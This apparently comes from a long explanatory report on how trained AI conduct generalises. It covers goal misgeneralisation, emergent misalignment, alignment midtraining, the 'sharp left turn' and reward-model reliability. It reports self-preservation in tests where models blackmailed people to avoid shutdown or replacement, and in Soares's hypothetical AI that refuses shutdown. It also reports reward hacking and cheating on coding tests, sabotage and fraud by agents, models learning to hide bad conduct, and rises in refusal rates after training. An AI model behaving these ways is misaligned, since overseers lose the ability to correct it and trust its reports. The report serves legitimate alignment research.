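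Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that such designs probably only make a model "forget a little bit less". People still have to prepare the data, whereas a system that learned as people do would have to collect its own from new experiences and work out what problem it was facing. Nobody had shown such a system. Researchers disagreed about how soon one would arrive. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, while Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher on Nested Learning, doubted that his own results were enough.

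### Whether notes can replace new weights

Some people think lasting updates are unnecessary. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI wrote that larger systems would become indistinguishable from human learners without any special method. The ARC-AGI-3 results partly support him. Frieder's system for these games kept confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that remained available after the model's input filled up. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. In the same competition, Alexis Fox and colleagues won the best paper prize for giving a model a complete record of its observations and actions, which it could search with code.

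The table of scores also shows a weakness of notes. GPT-6 Astra could write down anything between moves, but it scored 37 points lower with notes alone than when its reasoning was also kept. The notes evidently left out things it later needed. Summaries have the same defect, though less severely, and the losses could accumulate over months of work without being noticeable in a single game.

Notes also suit some kinds of knowledge better than others. The rules of a game fit on a page, but the difference between tumour and normal tissue under an unfamiliar stain is much harder to put into words, and a model may need thousands of labelled slides to learn it. A longer input can hold more examples, and some models accept one or two million tokens, but the model must process the examples again whenever it needs them. A model with fixed weights must also already be able to do what a note describes.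 If it lacks the skill altogether, training is more promising, as the gains from test-time training on hard problems suggest.

A fair comparison would give two copies of a model the same months of experience in an unfamiliar job, then test both on new tasks and their old ones. One copy would only keep notes, while the other would also update its weights. If the copy with only notes did as well as the other, continual learning would matter mainly for cost.

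Lasting updates would also complicate safety testing. The computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at Davos in 2026 that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid once a model has changed. Notes can alter a model's behaviour too, but a person can read them, and deleting them restores the tested system. However, outsiders cannot read the reasoning that raised Astra's score to 99.9%, because of the form in which OpenAI's software stores it.

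## Whether trained conduct carries over to new situations

A network can keep its skills in an unfamiliar situation but use them for the wrong purpose. For example, a game-playing agent may still dodge every obstacle but head to the wrong place, because its ability carried over and its goal did not. This differs from a model failing at sums longer than those it was trained on, which is a loss of ability.

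### Getting the coin or going right

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is its only source of reward. The training levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

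Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It is another problem of identifiability, because two goals can agree on every training level, much as the sine and its polynomial agree on the training points. The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only by getting the coin, so defining it more carefully would not have helped.

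To distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ through the new environment. Either the agent is pursuing some goal R, or it is following some rule d that has no goal behind it:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) η(d)

Here η is the prior probability of each goal or rule. The agent's goal has misgeneralised if its reward is low but p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

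It is also hard to tell which goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests it had learned to go right. But the critic, a second output that the training method uses to estimate future reward, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. The agent's actions and its reward estimates thus implied different goals, neither of which was the coin.

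Agents made other mistakes in other games. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half the keys.

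A little variety in training can prevent this. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents did much better when the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to go for coins anywhere. Some tasks need more variety. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, agents kept relying on its location until the cheese could appear across a fairly large area.

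When the training data leave the goal open, inductive bias and earlier training determine what the agent learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Most agents trained on one object and then on a second. Brown and Young then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects and found that its choices were fairly consistent. They gave each object a score and assumed that an agent prefers A to B with probability

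1 / (1 + e^(score(B) − score(A))).

These scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, and reversing the stages could change the result. In edge learning, a wrong goal learned early may therefore survive later steps. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, but the agent that chose the yellow gem had relied on colour. Even in simple mazes, it is hard to guess which feature an agent will rely on, although Brown and Young could predict many of the preferences from the agents' training history.

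Earlier training has a similar effect on language models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different documents, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred more affordable art and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

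A model can do well on distant topics without having learned the intended rule. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, studied reward models, which score other models' answers during training. One trained to judge answers to programming instructions was 84% accurate on American history, where guessing would give 50%. But specially written tests showed that such models often favoured answers that resembled ordinary internet text over answers that followed the instructions. For example, many failed when an instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying it.

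### Bad conduct that spreads

Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in many other ways. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). This is called emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means in conflict with what a model's developers intend.

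*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The apparent intention behind the code therefore seems to matter more than the code itself. A common explanation is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of characters from their original training text, and that fine-tuning on harmful answers makes a malicious character more likely.

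Ordinary tests can miss misalignment caused by fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. On standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25%. With only 20% insecure code, it was still 22%. Training on up to 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code did not fully remove the problem. GPT-4.1 also became misaligned after training on insecure code requested for educational purposes, but only when prompts resembled those used in training.

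Rewarding a model on one set of tasks can make its behaviour worse on another. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small model to answer either as "Alice", who refused questions labelled B, or as "Bob", who refused questions labelled A. Rewarding correct answers to A questions made the model always answer as Alice, so its accuracy on identical questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

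### Good conduct that spreads

If bad conduct can spread from narrow training, good conduct might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), using 15 desirable traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. A language model wrote realistic conversations that called for these traits in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering, and wrote criteria for scoring the answers.

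In one conversation, a user wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for an important visit in 50 minutes, which would normally require a firmware update. A good answer avoids updating every robot for a cosmetic gain. It proposes another solution or limits the update to a few robots on their chargers, and it states the remaining risk.

Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on 5% trait conversations and 95% standard data, and compared it with a baseline trained with the same amount of computing on standard data alone. On new conversations of the same kind, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.61. They also ran 53 independently built evaluations, which covered deception, safety, health advice and reward hacking (getting a reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is checked). The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 44, and the mean gain across all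 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty gains and three losses were statistically significant.

Three further experiments examined where the gains came from:

| Content of the 5% | What earned a reward | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health conversations only | Beneficial traits | Outside health | Better than the baseline on 17 of 19, with a mean gain of 11.3 points |
| Every domain except health and science | Beneficial traits | Health and mental health | Gains similar to those from training on all domains |
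| Every domain | General helpfulness and following instructions | Ten varied evaluations | No significant gains, compared with seven when traits earned the reward |

The health-only experiment is the closest counterpart to emergent misalignment. Training on good answers about health made the model less likely to cheat on coding tasks that had no honest solution, raising its score for avoiding cheating from 0.14 to 0.40. The general-reward experiment used the same conversations as the main one, so the gains must have come from rewarding the traits rather than from the conversations alone.

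Part of the improvement came from refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.11 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 evaluations measured the trained traits directly. On the other 13, the average gain was about 0.06, and there was almost no gain on tests of scheming and of deceptive reasoning.

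A model might also behave better only because it recognises that it is being tested. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, which a model is less likely to recognise as a test. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 14 of them, but the mean gain was only 3.6 points, which implies a mean gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The two groups of evaluations measured different things, so recognising tests may not explain the gap, but 3.6 points is probably a better guide to the benefit in ordinary use.

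The trait-trained model was also harder to push into bad behaviour. When the prompt told the models to give bad medical advice, the baseline's average score on health evaluations fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice also damaged the trait-trained model's general conduct much less than it damaged the conduct of a model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. Because that comparison did not use the usual baseline, the extra resistance may have come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the trait training.

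These tests may not have been far outside the training distribution. The health-only model was tested on new subjects and formats, but not necessarily on a new kind of conduct. For example, in one health conversation the model is rewarded for withdrawing a claim about a medical study that it cannot verify, and the deception tests measure the same kind of honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this, and suggest that a few general tendencies may underlie many kinds of good behaviour.

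Their own data support this only weakly. Across 13 OpenAI models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of 0.11, which is low but more than chance would produce. A single common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15–21% expected by chance. Good conduct therefore seems to have a shared component, but a high score on one evaluation only weakly predicts a high score on another.

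### Good conduct that fades

Developers can also try to influence a model's conduct through the text it trains on. Language models train on many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. According to one hypothesis, called self-fulfilling misalignment, models learn from these texts how an AI is expected to behave and then behave that way.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text was artificial documents about AIs that behaved well in difficult situations. In tests that offered a choice between a good and a bad action, this model chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. On questions with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

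Much of the difference remained after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When the prompt told both models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the added documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, and the other chose it 34% of the time. But these tests were all multiple-choice questions, which do not show how a model would act on a real task.

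OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment that did include such tasks. Midtraining is a stage between the original training and post-training. OpenAI made three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 of the documents by Tice and colleagues in which AIs behaved well (about 340 million tokens), and another on the same number of documents in which AIs behaved badly. The third had no midtraining. All three then had the same post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI left out safety training, which could have hidden or strengthened the effect of the documents.

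The effect weakened as the tests became less like the documents:

| Type of test | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Choose between a good and a bad action in situations like those in the documents | Good documents gave the best scores and bad documents the worst |
| Conversations | Answer in situations that tempted it to deceive, blackmail or remove safety checks | Good and bad documents gave similar scores on five of seven tests |
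| Agentic tasks, where the model acts over several steps | Work without secretly breaking rules or cheating on impossible coding tasks | No significant difference on average between the three versions |

In the conversations, both versions trained on extra documents did at least as well as the version without them. On one test, the version trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may make it more prominent for the model, however the AIs in them behave. These results count against self-fulfilling misalignment, at least for a model that goes through as much subsequent training as this one.

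OpenAI tested only one kind of document, added at one stage. It also used fairly few tokens, whereas Tice and colleagues had used about 5.5 billion, 16 times as many. All three versions scored well on the multiple-choice questions, which left less room for improvement. OpenAI did not check whether the documents made the model better at recognising tests.

### Why the two OpenAI experiments differ

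Both experiments used some of the same kinds of agentic tests, such as coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. How much the tests differed from training therefore cannot fully explain why conduct carried over in one experiment and faded in the other.

The training differed in kind and timing. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the model for its own good answers, whereas the midtraining documents only described how other AIs behaved. The trait conversations were part of reinforcement learning until the end, and the tests followed directly, but the midtrained models went through a long period of training in other skills before the agentic tests.

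In the midtraining experiment, these documents, in this quantity, did not produce better conduct on agentic tasks after ordinary training in reasoning. The documents may never have had that effect, or later training may have removed it. The trait experiment shows that rewarding good conduct can improve behaviour in other subjects, but it does not show whether the improvement would survive a long period of ordinary reinforcement learning. A direct comparison would give one model the documents and another the rewards, then put both through the same later training and tests.

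Other experiments suggest that training on documents improves conduct more when later training also addresses conduct. Li and colleagues also trained models on documents that explained principles of good behaviour, then fine-tuned them on conversations that applied those principles. The tests placed the models in fictional companies where they could leak data or endanger someone to avoid being replaced. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone lowered the rate nearly as much. However, in one model, enough fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning worked about as well without the documents.

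In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on similar documents about the constitution, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave. They found that the improvement could last through reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning was aimed at preventing harm, whereas the later training in OpenAI's experiment covered only mathematics, coding and reasoning. A plausible explanation is that documents influence how a model interprets later examples of good conduct, as in the cheese experiment, and do little when there are no such examples.

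### Training on reasons instead of similar cases

Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models on safety data that consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. In fictional tests where the models could act through tools, they sometimes blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to how little of the safety data involved tools.

Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the tests, but the rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens of such examples it fell to about 1%.

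Training on only 3 million tokens of a very different kind of conversation produced the same improvement. In these conversations, the user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, so the AI neither used tools nor faced the temptation itself. This model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. The quality of the advice mattered, because the rate of harmful actions rose to 19% without the step in which Claude revised its answers to fit the constitution.

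Edge learning relies on new cases being close to familiar ones, but for conduct, the similarity between the training examples and the test did not reliably predict what the model would learn. Thousands of examples of the right action had little effect without the reasons for it, while training on advice about other people's dilemmas carried over to the model's own actions. Training on cases close to a test can also improve the score without correcting the wider problem, which makes the test less useful for detecting that problem.

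Researchers still need to look for other problems, even though the blackmail problem has been solved. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more failures in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud.

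## Whether good conduct generalises as far as ability

Developers have so far found and corrected failures such as blackmail one kind at a time. Whether they can keep doing so depends partly on how a model behaves once its abilities extend far beyond its training. Some researchers expect ability to carry over to new situations better than good conduct does. Others expect a model's grasp of what people value to carry over better than its ability to act.

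### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the pessimistic case in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects some AI system will eventually generalise well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, without specific training for its most impressive feats. He predicts that its good conduct will then prove shallow and fail to generalise. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

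He illustrates it with a fictional company that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI follows instructions in English, lets operators remove it from a game, and answers moral questions correctly. The company also trains it out of a habit of convincing itself that bad outcomes are unlikely. When its abilities increase sharply, this correction still holds because accurate thinking helps with any goal, but the AI is no longer willing to be shut down, because that would stop it from achieving its goal.

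Soares explains the difference by comparing ability to a well that systems slide into. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so different systems converge on them. But these skills serve almost any goal, so becoming more skilled does not move a system towards the goal its developers wanted.

His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes, and it gave them desires for food and sex that helped them do so. When people later became able to understand genetics, they kept these desires instead of making the spread of their genes their aim, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

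The analogy between evolution and AI training is imperfect. Soares accepts that human developers have an advantage over natural selection, which could not foresee problems or supervise anyone. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not reward them for pursuing it deliberately. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about human values before developers begin to train their conduct. Evolution is good evidence that ability can generalise without the original aim, but weak evidence of how likely this is in AI.

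*Sharp Left Turn*, a review of the post, stresses that the claim is about a mechanism, not an observation that ability has so far generalised further than good conduct. This makes the claim hard to test on existing models. Soares said in advance that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, and admitted that sceptics might see no reason to change their minds until it was too late. He said he might reconsider if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp turn, though he could not specify them. Models have since solved open mathematical problems and learned unfamiliar games without any change as abrupt as the one he describes. This counts somewhat against his claim, but people chose those tasks and could check the results.

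### Why ability may correct itself when values do not

Later versions of the argument, including one from August 2026, contain more detailed reasons why training should favour ability. One premise is that ability lowers almost any training loss. A developer who mislabels some data or misunderstands a task still rewards the model for finding patterns and planning, and even a model that learns to cheat on a coding test learns something about code.

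Good conduct has no such advantage, and it can reduce reward. Suppose that graders prefer the honest answer in 95% of cases and a flattering falsehood in the rest. A model that is always honest gives the preferred answer 95% of the time, while one that predicts what the graders want to hear can give it every time, so training favours the second model. This problem arises even within the training distribution.

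The argument also assumes that reality corrects mistaken beliefs. For example, if a coding agent wrongly believes that a function sorts lists from largest to smallest, its program produces nonsense, and the agent finds the error and corrects its belief without help from its developers. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes this as reality "hitting back" against wrong predictions.

On this argument, nothing except the trainers corrects an agent's mistaken values in the way that a crashing program corrects its coding mistakes. Suppose the agent has learned to want to help users, but also to want them to depend on it. No program crashes when it acts on the second desire. The agent might notice that desire and disapprove of it, but it would be judging by its other values, which may also be slightly wrong. A strong desire to have the values its trainers intended would solve the problem, but the trainers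 would first have to instil that desire.

These premises are too strong. Narrow training often produces narrow ability, as it did in the models that could handle only four-letter strings. The rules of Go corrected KataGo only in positions that its games reached. People also respond to bad conduct by complaining about a model or retraining it, but they can respond only to conduct they notice, and this may teach the model to hide its bad conduct. Beliefs still differ from values in an important way, because an experiment can refute a belief that everybody holds but cannot show that everybody values the wrong thing.

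### The case that judgement reaches further

The opposing argument, from 2024, rests on the difference between judging an outcome and bringing it about. Someone who has no idea how to design a bridge still knows they don't want it to collapse. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. Most human problems come from being unable to reach a goal or not knowing what one wants, and few come from mistaking a bad outcome for a good one. If AI systems are similar, their sense of which outcomes are good should stay ahead of their ability to produce them.

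The way developers build reward models supports this. A reward model is often a language model with a small addition, sometimes a single layer, that turns the model's internal signals into a score. This can work only if the language model already represents most of what the judgement requires. It can learn this from ordinary text, because people often write about what they value.

Judgement also has an advantage over ability when a system is uncertain. An agent that cannot tell whether an outcome would be good can assume it would be bad and choose something else. The agent may miss some opportunities, but this is usually safe. Assuming the worst helps much less when an agent doesn't know how to make an engine work.

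In many computational problems, checking an answer is easier than finding one. An example is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. With 20 points, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, but checking one means looking up only 20 connections.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to check answers without learning to produce them. It counts a reward model r as a verifier if, for every problem x, every right answer y⁺ and every wrong answer y⁻,

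r(x, y⁺) ≥ r(x, y⁻) + δ,

where δ is a fixed positive margin. In an accompanying experiment, language models learned to distinguish right Hamiltonian cycles from wrong ones accurately, although they could not produce a single right one themselves.

This difference may also explain why developers get better results by training a reward model on people's preferences and then training a language model against it than by training the language model directly on the preferences. This is puzzling because the reward model cannot contain more information than the preferences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tested several explanations in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. The best supported was that when answers are easier to check than to produce, the reward model is simple to learn, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among ways of answering that some simple reward model would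 rate best.

### Reward models on harder problems

If judgement generalises further than ability, a judge trained on easy problems should be useful on hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* using MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained reward models to judge solutions at levels 1 to 3, then used them at levels 4 and 5.

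One use was to choose among many solutions from the same language model. Each solution yᵢ votes for its final answer aᵢ, with a weight equal to its score r(yᵢ), so the chosen answer is

argmax over a of Σ r(yᵢ), summed over solutions with aᵢ = a.

This weighted vote beat an ordinary majority vote, and the advantage was larger on the harder problems.

The reward model helped less when it was used for training. A model with 7 billion weights solved 12.2% of the hard problems at first, and 14.1% after reinforcement learning on easy problems with known answers. When training also included hard problems that only the reward model scored, it solved 14.9%. Judging from the overall scores, the test had about 260 hard problems, so the last gain is about two problems. With different data and another training method, adding hard problems lowered accuracy on hard problems to 10.7%, compared with 16.0%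 after training on easy problems alone.

Sun and colleagues conclude that judges generalise from easy to hard problems better than the models that produce solutions. Their evidence is indirect, because they mostly measured how much the judge improved the final answers, not how often it was right. The models that produced solutions also generalised fairly well. One with 34 billion weights scored 32.2% on the whole test after learning only from solutions to easy problems, and 35.4% after learning from solutions to problems of all difficulty levels.

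Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, measured the accuracy of judges directly. They collected 3,400 solutions to mathematical problems, and experts marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. A judge had to find that step or recognise that the solution was right. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on wrong solutions, a, and on right ones, b:

F = 2ab/(a + b).

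A judge that approves everything therefore scores zero. The table adds a later reward model, with figures from *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025).

| Judge | School problems | Olympiad-level problems |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B, a reward model | 70.8 | 21.0 |
| Reward model trained on human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a later reward model | 82.4 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o, a general model | 79.2 | 53.5 |
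| o1-mini, a reasoning model | 93.2 | 82.4 |

Every judge did worse on harder problems. The best judge was a model that reasons at length before answering, which suggests that good judgement depends on some of the same abilities as solving the problem. Judgement may therefore improve along with ability, but these results do not show it improving faster. All of these models are old by 2026 standards, so the pattern matters more than the exact scores.

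Some reward models learned from automatic labels, which count a step as right if it tends to lead to the right final answer. Zheng and colleagues found that these labels become misleading on hard problems. Among solutions with a right final answer, 3.5% contained an error on the school problems and 51.8% did on the hardest set. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics also found judging difficult. They hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. The researchers still discarded about 30% of the solutions being judged, mostly because too few experts agreed.

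Other evidence on learning from easy problems is mixed. According to *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), some studies found easy training data almost as good as hard data for hard tests, while others found hard data better. Many of these studies divided problems only into "easy" and "hard".

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods for getting true-or-false judgements from a language model using labels from a much easier task, or no labels at all. Their test cases were less clear-cut than mathematics. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by accuracy.

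Another of their tests mixed solutions to mathematical problems with opinions on political questions, which have no agreed answer. A good judge would be confident about the solutions and unsure about the opinions, but every method was about equally confident about both. This matters for the idea of treating uncertain outcomes as bad, because that caution protects a system only when it can detect its own uncertainty.

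The methods sometimes worked. One judge, trained only to say which of two numbers was larger, could tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. It scored 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a small one, where guessing would score 0.5. Letting the models reason in writing first might have helped, but Canavan and colleagues did not allow it.

### Knowing, judging and acting

People in this debate can conflate three things a model might do: know what people value, judge new cases as people would, and act on that judgement. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

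Few people doubt that language models have learned a lot about common human values, but this does not reassure Soares. He argues by analogy that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but a more intelligent chimpanzee would be no more likely to give up its hunger for the sake of its genes. What models learn from text also has gaps where preferences are unusual. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test that always counted the poem mentioning the sun as the better of two. Without labels, the model could not infer this rule, and its choices were no better than chance.

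Judging new cases is harder. A person deciding whether an unprecedented way of life would count as human flourishing can imagine it and consult their own feelings. A model has to extend a concept it learned from text, and features of that concept that usually occur together may not do so in a new case. Models already reason sensibly about many invented scenarios, which is encouraging, but those scenarios may be less new than they seem because the training data include a great deal of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

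A model may also judge a case well but not act on that judgement. Even in the simple game CoinRun, an agent's estimates of reward implied a different goal from its actions. Developers usually connect judgement to action by training a model to earn high scores from a judge, but this also rewards the model for actions that the judge mistakenly scores highly. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is bad but scores higher than any good plan. A system that picks the highest-scoring of 10 plans will choose a bad one about 0.1% of the time, but if it searches 100,000 plans, it will almost certainly choose a bad one.

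The judge therefore has to become more reliable as the model searches more thoroughly. Sun and colleagues may have seen a mild form of this problem when picking the highest-scoring solution worked less well than the weighted vote. They suspect that picking this way exploited errors in the reward model.

The optimistic argument is mainly about how well a system can judge what is right, and Soares is mainly concerned with how it will act, so both could be right. A system could understand human values better than any person does and still pursue something else. The experiments in which rewarding good conduct improved a model's behaviour on other subjects are more relevant to his concern than any test of moral knowledge. But they did not follow a model through long periods of unsupervised work in which it made discoveries and acquired new options.

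### How people extend their values

People, too, may extend their values step by step. On this view, institutions settle new cases one at a time, so nobody has to work out in advance what privacy will mean for every future technology. If a law protects letters but doesn't mention email, a court has to decide whether the law covers email. Once the court has ruled, people adjust their expectations, and the next dispute, perhaps about files stored online, starts from that ruling.

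Musical taste changes in a similar way. Some musicians try things at the edge of what listeners recognise, and listeners keep what they like. The successful experiments become familiar, and other musicians can build on them. This is edge learning with human judgement in place of a verifier. It relies on the optimists' premise that judgement generalises further than the ability to produce, but judgement only needs to be one step ahead each time. A sense of what makes music good is simpler than a finished piece, so it should remain useful further from familiar music than the ability to compose does.

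Extending good conduct step by step requires a trustworthy judge at each step. An AI that settled its own new cases would be training on its own labels, and models trained this way on arithmetic collapsed when too many of the labels were wrong. A proof checker can catch a mathematical mistake, but nothing equivalent exists for values. People could judge instead, but they would have to understand each case, and an AI might raise new questions faster than they could settle them.

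Small steps can also lead far in a bad direction. Courts enforced slavery for centuries, and an ancient Egyptian might regard modern morality as the result of a series of mistakes. Supporters of the step-by-step approach can reply that extrapolating at once also requires a trustworthy judge, and that this judge must see much further ahead. This is a good reply as long as people can still reverse a bad ruling.

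### Value generalisation as a missing skill

The mathematician and AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has a different explanation. He thinks people do have a skill for handling new cases, much of it unconscious, which current AI systems lack. A person notices that a situation does not fit the usual categories, finds the concepts that matter in it, and weighs them to reach a verdict. Language models are good at the weighing and can compare what several moral theories imply, but their verdict is only as good as the description they start from. A description that leaves out the central facts can make a loving relationship sound like slavery.

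Armstrong tried this on Claude Fable 5 with an old story. Plato is said to have defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes to have answered by holding up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, which does not mention a bird, Diogenes has caught a pale little fellow and insists that anyone so stupid cannot be human. The model concluded that the fellow was clearly human and did not raise the possibility that he was a chicken. This is weak evidence of a missing skill, since most people who read only that description would probably make the same mistake.

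Armstrong's argument that values need special treatment is stronger. A system that only predicts events can drop the concept "human" if another concept predicts better, but a system meant to care about humans always needs something to fill that role, however much the world changes. He wants to build an explicit method for extending values into an AI's goals while the AI is still weak. Even noticing that a case is new would be useful, because the system could then stop and ask a person.

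Armstrong accepts that the same skill would make AI systems more capable in general, which is a serious drawback. His broader claim that current systems lack this kind of generalisation altogether is also hard to reconcile with how quickly models learned the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. The claim is more plausible for values, which lack the feedback a game gives when a player guesses its rules wrong. His standard for success is that an AI should extend human values at least as well as a person would, and testing this would again require people whose judgement of new cases can be trusted.

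## Acting cautiously and asking for help at the edge

Learning in small steps works when someone can correct each mistake before the next step, but some mistakes are irreversible. A self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. An agent learning to handle new situations in the real world therefore has to avoid certain mistakes without having made them before. It might do so by recognising unfamiliar situations and getting help before it acts.

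### Why copying a teacher is not enough

In imitation learning, an expert performs a task and a network learns to choose the same action in each state, such as the steering angle for each view of a road. But when the network drives, its own actions determine the next view. An expert driver rarely drifts onto the verge, so the demonstrations contain little about how to get back from it. One small steering error can take the car there, where the network is likely to make more errors.

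Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how fast these errors can build up. Let ε be the copy's error rate in the states that the expert visits, T the number of steps, and J the expected total cost, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The square appears because an error can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil all the steps after it. Suppose that ε is 1%, T is 100 and each wrong action costs 1. The expected number of wrong actions depends on what an error does to later steps:

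| After a wrong action | Expected wrong actions in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Later steps are unaffected | 1 |
| Every later action is wrong until a second slip cancels the first | 29 |
| Every later action is wrong | 37 |
| Worst case that the bound allows | 100 |

If every action after the first mistake is also wrong, a 10-step task has about 0.5 expected errors, and a 100-step task has about 70 times as many.

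Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects corrections in the states that the network itself reaches:

1. Train the network on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the network perform the task, and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those states.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain, and return to step 2.

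After enough rounds, at least one of the trained networks satisfies

J(network) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + a constant.

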